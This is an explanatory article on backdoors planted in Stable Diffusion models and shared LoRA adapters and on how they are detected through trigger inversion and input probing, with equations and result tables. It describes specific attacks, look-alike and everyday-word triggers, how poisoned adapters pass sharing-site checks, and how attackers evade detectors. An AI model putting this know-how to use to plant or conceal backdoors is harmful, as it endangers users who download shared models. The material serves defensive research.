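# Trigger inversion and input probing for backdoored text-to-image models and their adapters

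## Backdoors in text-to-image models and in shared adapters

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Security researchers usually test Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run. Most users download a model that somebody else trained, and many then add an adapter, a small extra file, often from a stranger, that gives the model a new character or drawing style. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the maker of a model or adapter has deliberately put in it. The model draws what the user asked for when given ordinary prompts, but if the prompt contains a certain word, phrase or typed character, the trigger, it draws something the attacker chose, the target.

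A user who tries a few dozen prompts will seldom hit the trigger by chance, so ordinary testing gives little protection. Detection methods include trigger inversion, which uses optimisation or search to work backwards from the model to a candidate trigger, and input probing, which changes a prompt or the model's handling of it and looks for an abnormal response. Both depend on the details of how the model turns a prompt into an image.

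### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model first passes the prompt through a text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion is a network called CLIP. According to *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), CLIP lower-cases the prompt, splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and pads the list to a fixed length. The full set of possible tokens is the encoder's vocabulary. CLIP then computes a vector for each token, called an embedding, which depends on both the token and its context, so "bank" gets different embeddings in "river bank" and "savings bank".

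The picture starts as random noise, and a second network, the denoising network (a U-Net in older versions of Stable Diffusion), removes that noise little by little. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, give the standard account of such diffusion models. Training takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

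The step number $t$ sets the proportions of image and noise, from almost all image at the early steps to almost all noise at the last one. The network receives the mixture $x_t$, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, the embeddings $c$ of the caption. It learns to predict the noise by minimising the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$. To make a new image, the model reverses this process, starting from pure noise and repeatedly predicting the noise and subtracting some of it. Stable Diffusion does both training and generation on compressed images, and a decoder expands the final result into pixels.

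An influential early design took 1,000 denoising steps. Later samplers (the procedures that carry out the reverse process) skip steps and lose some quality, but each image still takes many passes through a network, which has 0.86 billion parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5. This full run, called rendering, accounts for the largest share of the computation in many detectors.

The prompt steers denoising through cross-attention layers in the denoising network. Each layer multiplies every token's embedding $h$ by two weight matrices to give a key $W_K h$ and a value $W_V h$. Each region of the partly denoised image produces a query, and the better the query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value is added to the region. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt affects the image only through these layers, so any textual trigger must have some effect there, even when the attacker tampered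 with the text encoder upstream.

### Adapters

Teaching a model one new character by retraining all of its weights takes a lot of memory and produces another very large file. Low-rank adaptation, LoRA for short, avoids both. Researchers developed it for language models, as Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation notes, and it has become hugely popular for customising image models. The method leaves the base model (the full published model) as it is and adds to some of its weight matrices a change $\Delta W$, which is the product of two thin matrices:

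$$W' = W + \alpha\,\Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ is small, typically between 4 and 16 according to *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A matrix with 320 rows and 768 columns holds 245,760 numbers. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold $8 \times (320 + 768) = 8{,}704$, about 3.5% as many. The saving is similar over a whole model. Lyu and colleagues count 11 million parameters in an ordinary adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5, against 860 million in the base model. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives adapter file sizes of 2 to 200 MB.

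The factor $\alpha$ is the adapter's strength, which users set when they generate an image, normally between 0 (no effect) and 1. Adapter pages on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, list a recommended value. Because each adapter is added to the same base weights, users can load several at once, such as one for a character and one for a watercolour style. An adapter may change the denoising network, the text encoder, or both.

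Most shared adapters come with an activation word, which users put in the prompt to call up the character or style. Sharing sites call this a "trigger word". It works much like the hidden trigger of a backdoor, since both make the adapter produce particular content. They differ mainly in that the maker discloses the activation word and conceals the backdoor trigger. Finding a word with an unusually strong effect is therefore not enough to show that an adapter has a backdoor.

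Adapters are easier to inspect in one respect, because the file contains $\Delta W$ separately from the base model's weights. To get $\Delta W$ from a full downloaded model, the inspector has to identify the matching clean original and subtract its weights, and sometimes no such original is available.

### What an attacker needs from a backdoor

*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) describes the usual scenario. An attacker publishes a model, and a user downloads it from a site such as Hugging Face and checks its quality before accepting it. The check typically uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, with lower scores being better. The attacker wants the model to perform as well as a clean one when no trigger is present (utility) and to reliably produce the target when the trigger is present (specificity).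 A good FID is evidence only of utility, so a backdoored model that performs well without the trigger passes the user's check.

Researchers usually report specificity as an attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that yield the target. Measuring this for images takes some judgement because many different pictures could count as the target. Struppek and colleagues therefore used similarity scores between images and target descriptions instead, while Lyu and colleagues had a commercial AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the images into classes. Because the methods differ, success rates from different papers are only roughly comparable.

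### Where the backdoor sits

**Text encoder.** The attack in *Rickrolling the Artist* changes only Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder. Its best-known triggers are look-alike characters. The Latin, Cyrillic and Greek o look the same but are different Unicode characters, so the text encoder processes them differently. In one example, a prompt for boats on a lake that contains a Cyrillic o produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley. This kind of attack, a target-prompt backdoor, replaces the user's description with a fixed one. The other version, a target-attribute backdoor, keeps the scene but alters part of it, for example by making it black-and-white. Users rarely type a Cyrillic o by accident, so Struppek and colleagues suppose that a malicious prompt-improvement tool would insert it.

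They put as many as 32 backdoors into one encoder, and the triggers still produced their targets, with only a slight loss of accuracy on an unrelated image-classification test. Some triggered pictures kept traces of the original prompt, and in some cases one swapped character was not enough to set off the backdoor. A filter for non-Latin letters would stop the look-alike characters but not the emojis, acronyms and ordinary words that the attack can also use.

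**Denoising network.** VillanDiffusion backdoors a text-to-image model without changing its text encoder, which Chou and colleagues present as a first. The trigger is text in the caption, and the target is an image the attacker chooses. The same framework covers diffusion models that take no text. There the trigger is a pattern mixed into the starting noise, so a search through words would find nothing. The backdoor still works with many off-the-shelf samplers that the attacker does not control, so a user cannot count on removing it by switching to a faster one.

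The location of a backdoor affects which tests can detect it. Comparing a suspect encoder's embeddings with those of clean CLIP will not detect the VillanDiffusion backdoor, because that model's encoder is clean CLIP. A test for altered cross-attention weights will not detect Rickrolling.

Lyu and colleagues' MasqLoRA attack comes as an adapter that changes both the text encoder and the denoising network. In their main example, the adapter draws cars as advertised, but the prompt "a photo of a cool car" produces a cat. The trigger is an everyday adjective next to the adapter's subject, so a user could easily type it by chance. A second version hides in style adapters, where adding "high-quality" before the style's name produces nudity, gore or other disturbing content. It succeeded less often than the main version, in 75% to 88% of cases depending on the style and the kind of content.

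Three more attacks appear often as test cases. EvilEdit directly edits about 19 million of an existing model's 860 million weights, by Lyu and colleagues' count, so that the trigger makes the model generate the target. BadT2I poisons the training data, and in one version the trigger makes the model add a fixed patch of pixels to its images. PoisonLoRA, from Chen and colleagues, is an adapter attack that changes only the denoising network. One form, concept hijacking, ties common keywords to propaganda or advertising. The other, task injection, lets the model generate harmful images, but only when it is given a secret key.

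Concept hijacking and task injection differ in who types the trigger. In concept hijacking, victims unknowingly type it themselves, so a more ordinary keyword is better for the attacker. In task injection, only the attacker knows the trigger, and the victim is whoever hosts the model. Monitoring users' prompts for triggers would do little against task injection on a victim's home computer, but it could help a lot on a public image service.

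### Why adapters make good carriers

Much of the reason is that LoRAs are so numerous. Hugging Face's blog post *Beyond LoRA* (18 June 2026) reports that 7,111 of 10,000 sampled image-generation checkpoints (saved model files) were LoRAs, while only 374 used another lightweight method that the company's developers could identify. The sample came from an unnamed external site, the developers call their estimates imperfect, and the figures count available files rather than downloads or images made. Still, the result fits what the platforms report about themselves. PixAI (2026), an anime-art site, advertises more than 1.6 million adapters in a press release, and Chen and colleagues cite a case study in which Civitai trained 868,069 in a month.

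An adapter is also easier to get onto someone's machine than a tampered base model. Lyu and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on text-to-image models require the victim to download a compromised base model, whereas an adapter goes on top of a base that the user already has and trusts. Chen and colleagues describe how users choose adapters by preview images, descriptions and ratings. Civitai and the similar site Liblib scan preview pictures and may look for copied uploads, but they have no tools for finding malicious functions in the weights. When Chen and colleagues tried poisoned adapters on both sites, neither detected them. They have since reported the problem to the companies.

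Users merge adapters and upload the result as something new, so a poisoned adapter can end up in files whose makers meant no harm. Chen and colleagues found that PoisonLoRA kept nearly 100% attack success after more than five such merges. MasqLoRA was less robust. When Lyu and colleagues loaded four of their backdoored object adapters together, success fell from 99.8% to 91.6%, and for style adapters it fell from 81.4% to 65.5%.

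When Lyu and colleagues trained ordinary adapters on poisoned data, the attack success rate was only 5.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on the larger SDXL. Their own method, MasqLoRA, reached 99.8% and 99.6%. They think ordinary training fails because "car" and "cool car" have nearly the same embedding, and a low-rank change has too little capacity to produce opposite results for them.

The low figures come from one kind of trigger, an adjective attached to the thing the adapter draws, and from a single starting concept, the car, so they don't show that small adapters resist backdoors by nature. Triggers less closely tied to the adapter's subject don't face the same conflict. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TOKENSCANNER*, trained some adapters with the VillanDiffusion backdoor and others with Rickrolling, which they first converted from an attack on whole text encoders. They report that both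 kinds worked on clean and triggered prompts. Those attacks use look-alike characters and text added to the end of the prompt as triggers. The 5% is better read as a drawback of triggers that look completely natural, one that MasqLoRA then removes.

### Two detection questions, and how to score the answers

Model-level detection determines whether a model or adapter is backdoored without using a triggered prompt. Input-level detection determines whether a given prompt is activating a backdoor. Liu and Zhang stress that an input-level detector cannot clear an adapter, because it can only detect the backdoor when someone enters the trigger. A sharing site that screens uploads therefore needs model-level detection. Input-level detection is enough for a company that already runs a model and would rather block a few bad requests than withdraw it. White-box detectors use the network's weights or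 internal signals, while black-box detectors use only the prompts and finished images, which are all that a customer of an online service can access.

Nearly every detector computes a score, where higher means more suspicious, and flags any case whose score reaches a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored cases it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean cases it flags. Suppose a model-level detector gives four backdoored adapters the scores 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five clean ones the scores 7, 4, 2, 2 and 1. With the threshold at 5, it catches three of the four backdoored adapters, a TPR of 75%, and flags one of the five clean ones, an FPR of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches all four, but it also flags two clean adapters, which raises the FPR to 40%.

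The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The example has $4 \times 5 = 20$ pairs of one backdoored and one clean adapter. The backdoored adapters with scores of 9 and 8 each outscore all five clean ones, the one with 6 outscores four, and the one with 3 outscores three. The backdoored adapter therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, an AUC of 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

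A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. Researchers often test on equal numbers of backdoored and clean cases, but a real collection of adapters presumably contains far fewer backdoored ones, though nobody has a reliable count. If ten of 10,000 adapters were backdoored, a detector with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 10% would flag all ten along with 999 harmless ones, so someone would have to examine about a hundred adapters for every backdoor found. For a sharing site, the FPR and the work of checking each alarm may well matter more than the last few points of TPR.

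## Recovering a trigger hidden in the starting noise

The earliest trigger inversion methods for diffusion models look for a pattern in the random noise from which an image starts, rather than a word. VillanDiffusion and two other attacks from 2023, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, can plant such a trigger. The pattern might be a grey box or a small stop sign, and the target image a pink hat. Researchers have tested the defences mainly on small models that, unlike Stable Diffusion, take no prompt and generate random objects or faces. These models still show clearly why a defender can recover a trigger at all.

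### The trace that a noise trigger leaves

During training, noise goes into an image in many small steps. A single step is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_{t-1}$ is the slightly less noisy image, $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\alpha_t$ is a number just below 1 that comes from the model's noise schedule. The $\bar\alpha_t$ of the previous section is the product of $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_t$. BadDiffusion trains the network on a second process as well. This one starts from the target image $x_0^*$, and every step also mixes in a little of the trigger $\delta$, an array of numbers with the same shape as the noise:

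$$x_t^* = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1}^* + (1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,\delta + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

After the last step, $T$, almost nothing of the target remains and $x_T^*$ is approximately $\delta + \epsilon$. Generation runs the process in reverse, so the network has to take $\delta$ out again, bit by bit, on the way to the target. The sampler calculates each reverse step from the network's noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$:

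$$x_{t-1}^* = \frac{x_t^*}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} - c_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t^*,t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $\sigma_t$ sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds, and $c_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$ sets how much of the prediction it subtracts. Nothing else in this formula could remove the trigger, so $\epsilon_\theta$ must do it. Solving the backdoored forward step for $x_{t-1}^*$ gives the amount that has to go, which is $\frac{1-\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,\delta$. Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, set this equal to the term containing $\epsilon_\theta$ and get

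$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t^*,t) \approx \lambda_t\,\delta, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The approximation leaves out the ordinary noise in the prediction, which averages out over many random starts, and the target image, which contributes little in the first denoising steps, when $x_t^*$ contains hardly any image.

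The factor $\lambda_t$ depends on the noise schedule and is the same for every trigger. In the schedule that Truong and Le use, $\alpha_T$ is 0.98 and $\bar\alpha_T$ is almost zero, which makes $\lambda_T$ about 0.50. If one number in the trigger is 1 and the rest are 0, the average prediction at the first denoising step is about 0.5 in that position and 0 elsewhere. By the final step $\lambda_t$ has fallen to about 0.005, so nearly all the usable evidence is at the start of generation.

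A defender who has the model's weights can now search for $\delta$ by minimising

$$L(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^*(\delta,\epsilon),t) - \lambda_t\,\delta\big\|_2^2$$

In this loss, $x_t^*(\delta,\epsilon)$ is the sampler's output at step $t$ when it starts from $\epsilon+\delta$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random noises and steps, and $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ is the sum of squared differences. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how $L$ changes with each number in the candidate and adjusts them all slightly to lower $L$. For a 32-by-32 colour image, it adjusts 3,072 numbers at once. The defender needs neither real images nor knowledge of the target.

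### Elijah: one step, then a look at the images

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, were the first to build a detector this way, before anyone had the formula for $\lambda_t$. They avoided most of the problem by using only the first denoising step, where the input is simply noise plus the candidate:

$$L(\delta) = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\delta,\,T)] - \lambda\,\delta\,\big\|$$

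They tested $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on a subset of models and chose 0.5, which gave the best detection. Truong and Le's formula later gave almost the same value.

A low loss does not show that a model has a backdoor. The empty pattern $\delta = 0$ also brings the loss close to zero, in clean and backdoored models alike, because predictions for pure noise average out to about zero. The verdict has to come from what the recovered pattern does to the images, so An and colleagues add it to 16 fresh noises, render the results and compute two scores. One is the uniformity score, the average distance between pairs of images:

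$$S = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\,\|x_i - x_j\|$$

Despite the name, a low score means that the images are alike. The other score is the total variation loss, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels and is high for noisy images. A backdoored model that receives a working trigger should draw the same noise-free target 16 times, which makes both scores low. A clean model should draw varied and often degraded pictures.

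An and colleagues used the scores to classify models in two ways. If the defender has some backdoored models as well as clean ones, a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees) is trained on both. It was always tested on models from a different attack than the one used in training. If the defender has only clean models, a threshold on one of the scores is set so that 5% of those models fall below it. On 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, the random forest classified 98% to 100% correctly, depending on the attack. The uniformity threshold was 92% accurate on one group of BadDiffusion models and 100% accurate on every other group, and the total variation threshold was 96% to 100% accurate.

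They also tried two attacks that take the detector into account. In one, the attacker penalises the shift at step $T$ during training. In the other, the shift starts only at the next step. Both times, training failed to implant the backdoor, since the trigger reaches the target through the shift. This is good evidence against these two evasions, though a better-designed one might work better.

### More steps, and less need to know the attack

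Elijah's search works well on simple patterns such as white squares. When Truong and Le enlarged the triggers or changed their shapes, it often failed, which they attribute to its use of a single step. PureDiffusion instead samples a random step from the first ten and uses the correct $\lambda_t$ for each. Every round of the search runs the network from step $T$ down to the sampled step and then passes gradients back through all those runs, so memory limited the search to ten of the 1,000 steps.

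If the formula for $\lambda_t$ is unavailable, PureDiffusion measures it. The defender plants a known trigger $\hat\delta$ in a copy of the suspect model, runs the copy, and computes $\lambda_t = \epsilon_\theta \cdot \hat\delta / \|\hat\delta\|_2^2$, the coefficient for which $\lambda_t \hat\delta$ best fits the model's prediction $\epsilon_\theta$. This works because $\lambda_t$ does not depend on which trigger the model contains.

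Truong and Le compared the two methods on ten combinations of trigger and target, all planted with BadDiffusion in models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. On average, Elijah's patterns produced the target in 50% of images and PureDiffusion's in 88.75%, the same average as the true triggers. The individual rates differ in steps of 6.25%, which suggests a small sample of 16 images per trigger. PureDiffusion's patterns were not much closer to the true triggers than Elijah's. The distance from the true trigger (the square root of the summed squared differences) ranged from 28.9 to 41.9 for Elijah and from 26.9 to 38.8 for PureDiffusion, and in one combination PureDiffusion's was larger.

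One remaining drawback is that $\lambda_t$ depends on the attack. TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion spread the trigger over the steps differently from BadDiffusion, and a defender does not know in advance which of them, if any, the attacker used. *TERD* (2024) puts the existing attacks into one common form and uses the triangle inequality to derive a loss that a defender can compute. If two predictions made from different noises with the same trigger both lie near an unknown term chosen by the attacker, they must also lie near each other, and the defender can measure the distance between them without knowing the term. *TERD* then refines the first estimate of the trigger with a multi-step sampler.

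Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, combine the two ideas. They derive a $\lambda_t$ for each of the three attacks and run the multi-step search over the first 50 denoising steps. They then polish the result with a loss that compares two starts:

$$L_{DC} = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2}\big\|\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t^*(\delta,\epsilon_1),t)-n(\epsilon_1)\big)-\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t^*(\delta,\epsilon_2),t)-n(\epsilon_2)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

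The term $n(\epsilon)$ is the known, ordinary noise part of the prediction. The rest should be the same for both starts, because both lead to the same target. Used alone, the multi-step loss gave patterns that produced the target in 93% of images but were at a distance of 29.8 from the true trigger. The comparison loss alone gave 73% and a distance of 19.3. Using one loss after the other gave 93% and 18.3. An inversion takes about 40 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

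Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, ignore the noise prediction and work from the finished images. Their search renders a batch of images from noise plus the candidate and converts each into an embedding with CLIP's image encoder. It then changes the candidate to make the embeddings more alike:

$$\ell_s = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}\cos(Z_i, Z_j)}{|Z|^2}$$

Here $Z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $|Z|$ is the number of images, and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. The detector flags the model if at least half of the images fall into one cluster of near-duplicates, so it does not need a set of known backdoored models. This search requires no assumption about how the attacker spread the trigger over the steps, and it can also find a target that is a whole class of images, such as horses.

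The method is slow because it renders images in every round, for up to 100 rounds. On an older V100 card, one inversion took 8.4 minutes for BadDiffusion models, which need a 1,000-step sampler. It took 5.2 minutes for VillanDiffusion and 2.2 for TrojDiff, where a 50-step sampler was enough. An and colleagues report no inversion time for Elijah, but it needs only one pass through the network per round, so each round must take much less compute.

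### How well the detectors do

The table gives detection accuracy in percent. Truong and Le report separate figures for the attacks' default triggers, such as the grey box, and for more difficult ones, such as a large stop sign. Their rows list the default figure first.

| Method | Who tested it | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | An and colleagues | 100 | 98 | 100 |
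| Elijah | Jiang and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 50–100 |
| Elijah | Truong and Le | 75 / 33 | 58 / 38 | 28 / 28 |
| TERD | Truong and Le | 97 / 41 | 95 / 77 | 91 / 33 |
| Diff-Cleanse | Jiang and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 97–100 |
| 2025 framework | Truong and Le | 100 / 95 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 83 |

Elijah's results range from near-perfect to worse than guessing, and the low figures all come from researchers with a competing method. These researchers agree that Elijah does worst on VillanDiffusion, so the weakness is probably real, but its size is harder to judge. In Truong and Le's test on VillanDiffusion's default triggers, Elijah flagged 12% of the backdoored models and 40% of the clean ones. Failed inversions would make the two groups look alike, but they would not obviously lead Elijah to flag clean models more often, so its decision rule may also have been unsuited to the new models.

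Every method scores best in its inventors' own tests. Truong and Le tested 100 clean and 200 backdoored models, and Jiang and colleagues tested 177 clean and 196 backdoored ones. These samples are large enough to show that the methods work on these attacks, but too small to measure a false positive rate well below 1%, which a site with thousands of uploads would need.

### Telling a planted trigger from an adversarial input

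A search over thousands of numbers will always return some pattern, and an unusual response to that pattern does not prove that anybody planted it. Neural networks generally have adversarial inputs, which exploit accidents of ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues found that clean diffusion models have them too. Some patterns make a clean model draw nearly the same thing every time, usually a flat colour or meaningless noise. The researchers call these patterns natural triggers and planted ones artificial triggers.

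Their remedy uses entropy, which is close to zero for a plain black image and highest for random noise. An extra term in the loss penalises images with an entropy below 0.1 or above 8.5, on the assumption that an attacker's target is a recognisable picture. Accuracy was between 97% and 100% with this term, but without it fell to 65% for BadDiffusion, 51% for VillanDiffusion and 75% for TrojDiff, and the failed searches ended in flat colours or noise. Tightening the limits to 1.0 and 7.5 left the results almost unchanged. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who wants offensive pictures, but one who only wanted a service to fail could choose a blank target.

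Truong and Le's 2025 framework measures the average distance between images generated from ordinary noise, and between images generated from noise containing the recovered pattern. It flags the model if the average distance is at least five times as large for ordinary noise. An attacker can evade this test by planting several targets, which keeps the triggered images varied. With three targets, the test caught only 52% of backdoored models.

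The framework therefore also tests the recovered pattern, using a method from *TERD*. On a clean model, the search tends to drift towards a pattern of almost all zeros. The test measures how far the recovered pattern's distribution is from that of ordinary noise (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and compares the result with a threshold from clean models. It detected 97% of the models with three targets but only 24% of those whose trigger resembled noise.

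Truong and Le report that flagging a model when either test flags it brought accuracy to about 98% in both cases. They also report fewer false alarms for the combination than for either test alone. The combined rule would repeat every false alarm from each test, so the combined figures must come from different thresholds or runs.

A backdoor evidently responds to a family of patterns, so resemblance to the true trigger is not a useful check on a recovered one, even in the laboratory. An and colleagues found that the recovered pattern usually differs from the planted one and still works. In one experiment, they retrained a backdoored model for 20 updates so that it ignored the true trigger, and a new search found another pattern that produced the target.

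The most convincing way to confirm a backdoor is to look at the images. A clean model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles is unlikely to draw the same pink hat from 16 different noises. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point against Elijah, which correctly classified every model in one group of VillanDiffusion models even though its recovered triggers produced the target only 12% of the time. An inspector would have had no picture of the target to support those classifications.

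### Why the method does not carry over to words

The derivation of $\lambda_t$ requires the trigger and the prediction to be the same kind of object. A noise trigger is part of the array that the network denoises, and a scaled copy of it appears in the prediction. A word enters through the text embeddings and changes the image through cross-attention, so no fixed multiple of it appears in the prediction. Attackers who use words also tend to poison only the training data and leave the diffusion process unchanged, as Truong and Le point out, so its steps contain no trigger shift.

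Without that equation, the defender needs some other sign of success, and the target is unknown. Someone inspecting an image classifier can try each possible label in turn, but there is no such list of possible pictures. Diff-Cleanse uses loss of diversity, which requires no known target. This sign is less reliable in a text-to-image model because ordinary words also reduce diversity. Pictures of the Eiffel Tower tend to look alike, for example, and a backdoor that only turns the scene black-and-white leaves most of the variety in place.

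Words are also discrete, so gradient descent can't adjust them in small steps as it can with noise. No token lies a hundredth of the way from "cool" to "red", for example. A defender can optimise a continuous embedding instead, but the best vector may not correspond to any word a person could type.

The candidate noise pattern covers the whole array, so the search also finds the trigger's position. If the trigger is a grey box, the values outside it can stay near zero. A word trigger can appear anywhere in a prompt. It may be one swapped character or a phrase, or it may work only next to a particular word, as MasqLoRA's "cool" does before "car". CLIP's vocabulary has roughly 49,000 tokens, which makes more than two billion ordered pairs, even ignoring the rest of the prompt. Rendering even one image for each pair is infeasible, so a search for word triggers needs a way to rank candidates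 with less computation.

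## Searching for a trigger made of words

### The cost of trying every word

The simplest search puts each token in the vocabulary into a prompt such as "a photo of ...", renders a few images and looks for a token whose images have nothing to do with its meaning. Assume that CLIP's vocabulary has 49,400 tokens, that four images per token are enough, and that an image takes two seconds on one graphics card. One pass then takes

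$$49{,}400 \times 4 \times 2\ \text{s} = 395{,}200\ \text{s} \approx 110\ \text{hours}$$

That much computing time would be practical for a company checking a base model it plans to use for a long time, but not for a sharing site, where checking 10,000 adapters would take about 1.1 million hours, or 125 years on one card.

A single pass also covers only triggers that are one token long. Testing the roughly 2.4 billion ordered pairs of tokens at the same rate would take about 620 years. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^k$ triggers of length $k$, which is about $10^{70}$ for a sentence of 15 tokens. A pass with one fixed template can also miss a trigger such as MasqLoRA's "cool", because its images may look normal unless the prompt also contains "car".

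However, the defender does not need the exact trigger. In the adapters that Liu and Zhang examined, most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens with embeddings close to the trigger's, could also set off the backdoor. This gives a search more ways to succeed, but helps little if the backdoor needs two unrelated words together.

Adapters also allow a first pass that needs less compute. Liu and Zhang score every token from the weight change, and *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes a way to shortlist longer prompts, both without generating images. For a full model, the best-developed alternative to searching through words is to optimise an embedding.

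### One vector in place of the unknown words

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a model-level detector for text encoders. It inserts one extra vector $v$ into ordinary prompts and adjusts $v$ until the encoder responds as it would to a trigger. One vector can stand in for a trigger of any length. The defender needs the encoder's weights but not the trigger, the target or the training data.

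Wang and colleagues found a sign of success that does not depend on the target by comparing the embeddings of the tokens within a single prompt. If $x_i$ is the encoder's output for token $i$ and the prompt has $N$ tokens, the average similarity is

$$\text{Sim} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

The score is 1 when all the embeddings point in the same direction. In a test of 375 ordinary and 375 triggered prompts, the triggered ones consistently scored higher, typically around 0.8. Wang and colleagues call this effect feature assimilation.

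They trace it to self-attention, through which each token's embedding takes in information from earlier tokens. In a clean encoder, most of the attention goes to the start token, which opens every prompt. In a backdoored encoder that receives "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" is the trigger, most of it goes to "zzzz". All the other tokens then take in much the same content, leaving little information about the man and the glasses. During backdoor training, this shift in attention and the rise in similarity happen at almost the same time.

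AMDET searches for a $v$ that recreates this state. Let $P$ be an ordinary prompt and $P \oplus v$ the same prompt with $v$ inserted straight after the start token. Let $f$ be the suspect encoder and $f_{\text{anchor}}$ the anchor model, an encoder of the same family that the defender assumes to be clean, such as the official CLIP. Gradient descent then minimises the sum, over a set of 4,000 prompts, of

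$$-\sum_{i,j}\cos\big(f(P\oplus v)_i,\,f(P\oplus v)_j\big)\;+\;\lambda\cos\big(f(P),\,f(P\oplus v)\big)\;+\;\gamma\cos\big(f(P\oplus v),\,f_{\text{anchor}}(P\oplus v)\big)$$

The first term is the assimilation objective, which pulls the token embeddings together. The second pushes the suspect encoder's output away from the prompt's original meaning. The third pushes it away from the anchor model's output for the same input, so $v$ has to exploit behavior that the clean encoder lacks. Wang and colleagues give the weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another, so anyone repeating the work would have to resolve the discrepancy.

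AMDET flags the encoder as backdoored if it finds a $v$ that meets three conditions on test prompts:

1. The average similarity between token embeddings exceeds 0.8 for at least 99% of the prompts.
2. The cosine between the prompt's embedding with $v$ and without it is negative for at least 95% of the prompts.
3. At least 80% of the curvature values around $v$ are positive, which means that the loss surface is shaped like a bowl.

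The third condition is there because clean encoders can satisfy the first two. Wang and colleagues ran the search on OpenAI's official CLIP and found a vector that made a text-to-image model draw nearly identical pictures regardless of the rest of the prompt. They call this a natural backdoor feature. To distinguish it from a planted one, they move $v$ a little in two perpendicular directions, calculate the loss at points across that plane, and estimate the curvature of the loss surface at each point. The surface was a smooth, symmetrical bowl for backdoored encoders but lopsided and irregular for clean ones.

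Their explanation is that backdoor training explicitly optimises the trigger's feature, so the recovered $v$ sits at a true minimum. This is not quite convincing, because backdoor training changes the encoder's weights, not $v$. The curvature test is better regarded as relying on a pattern that held in their experiments.

### What AMDET detects and what it cannot

Wang and colleagues tested 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders, with triggers of 1 to 15 tokens. Half of the backdoors had a text target and half had an image target. Besides CLIP, they used LongCLIP, which accepts longer prompts, and SigLIP, a similar encoder trained with a different objective. They report precision, the share of flagged models that were backdoored, instead of an FPR. The FPRs in the table are calculated from the precision figures, assuming each test had equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders.

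| Encoder | TPR | FPR (calculated) | Similarity to true target | Time per encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91–92% | 13% | 0.86–0.88 | 5.6–6.3 min |
| LongCLIP | 95–98% | 13% | 0.83 | 3.7–4.9 min |
| SigLIP | 79–80% | 0% | 0.49–0.51 | 5.6–6.4 min |

The similarity column compares the encoder's output for a prompt containing the recovered $v$ with its output for the real trigger. For CLIP, the match is close enough that when Wang and colleagues loaded the recovered vectors into Stable Diffusion, the pictures had the same content as those from the real triggers. An inspector could therefore see what the attacker wanted the model to draw.

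The average time was 336 seconds on an RTX 4090, about 1,200 times shorter than the 110-hour rendering pass, and it hardly depended on the trigger's length. On CLIP, the TPR stayed above 90% for every length from 1 to 15 tokens. It was about 80% when an encoder contained several triggers (up to five).

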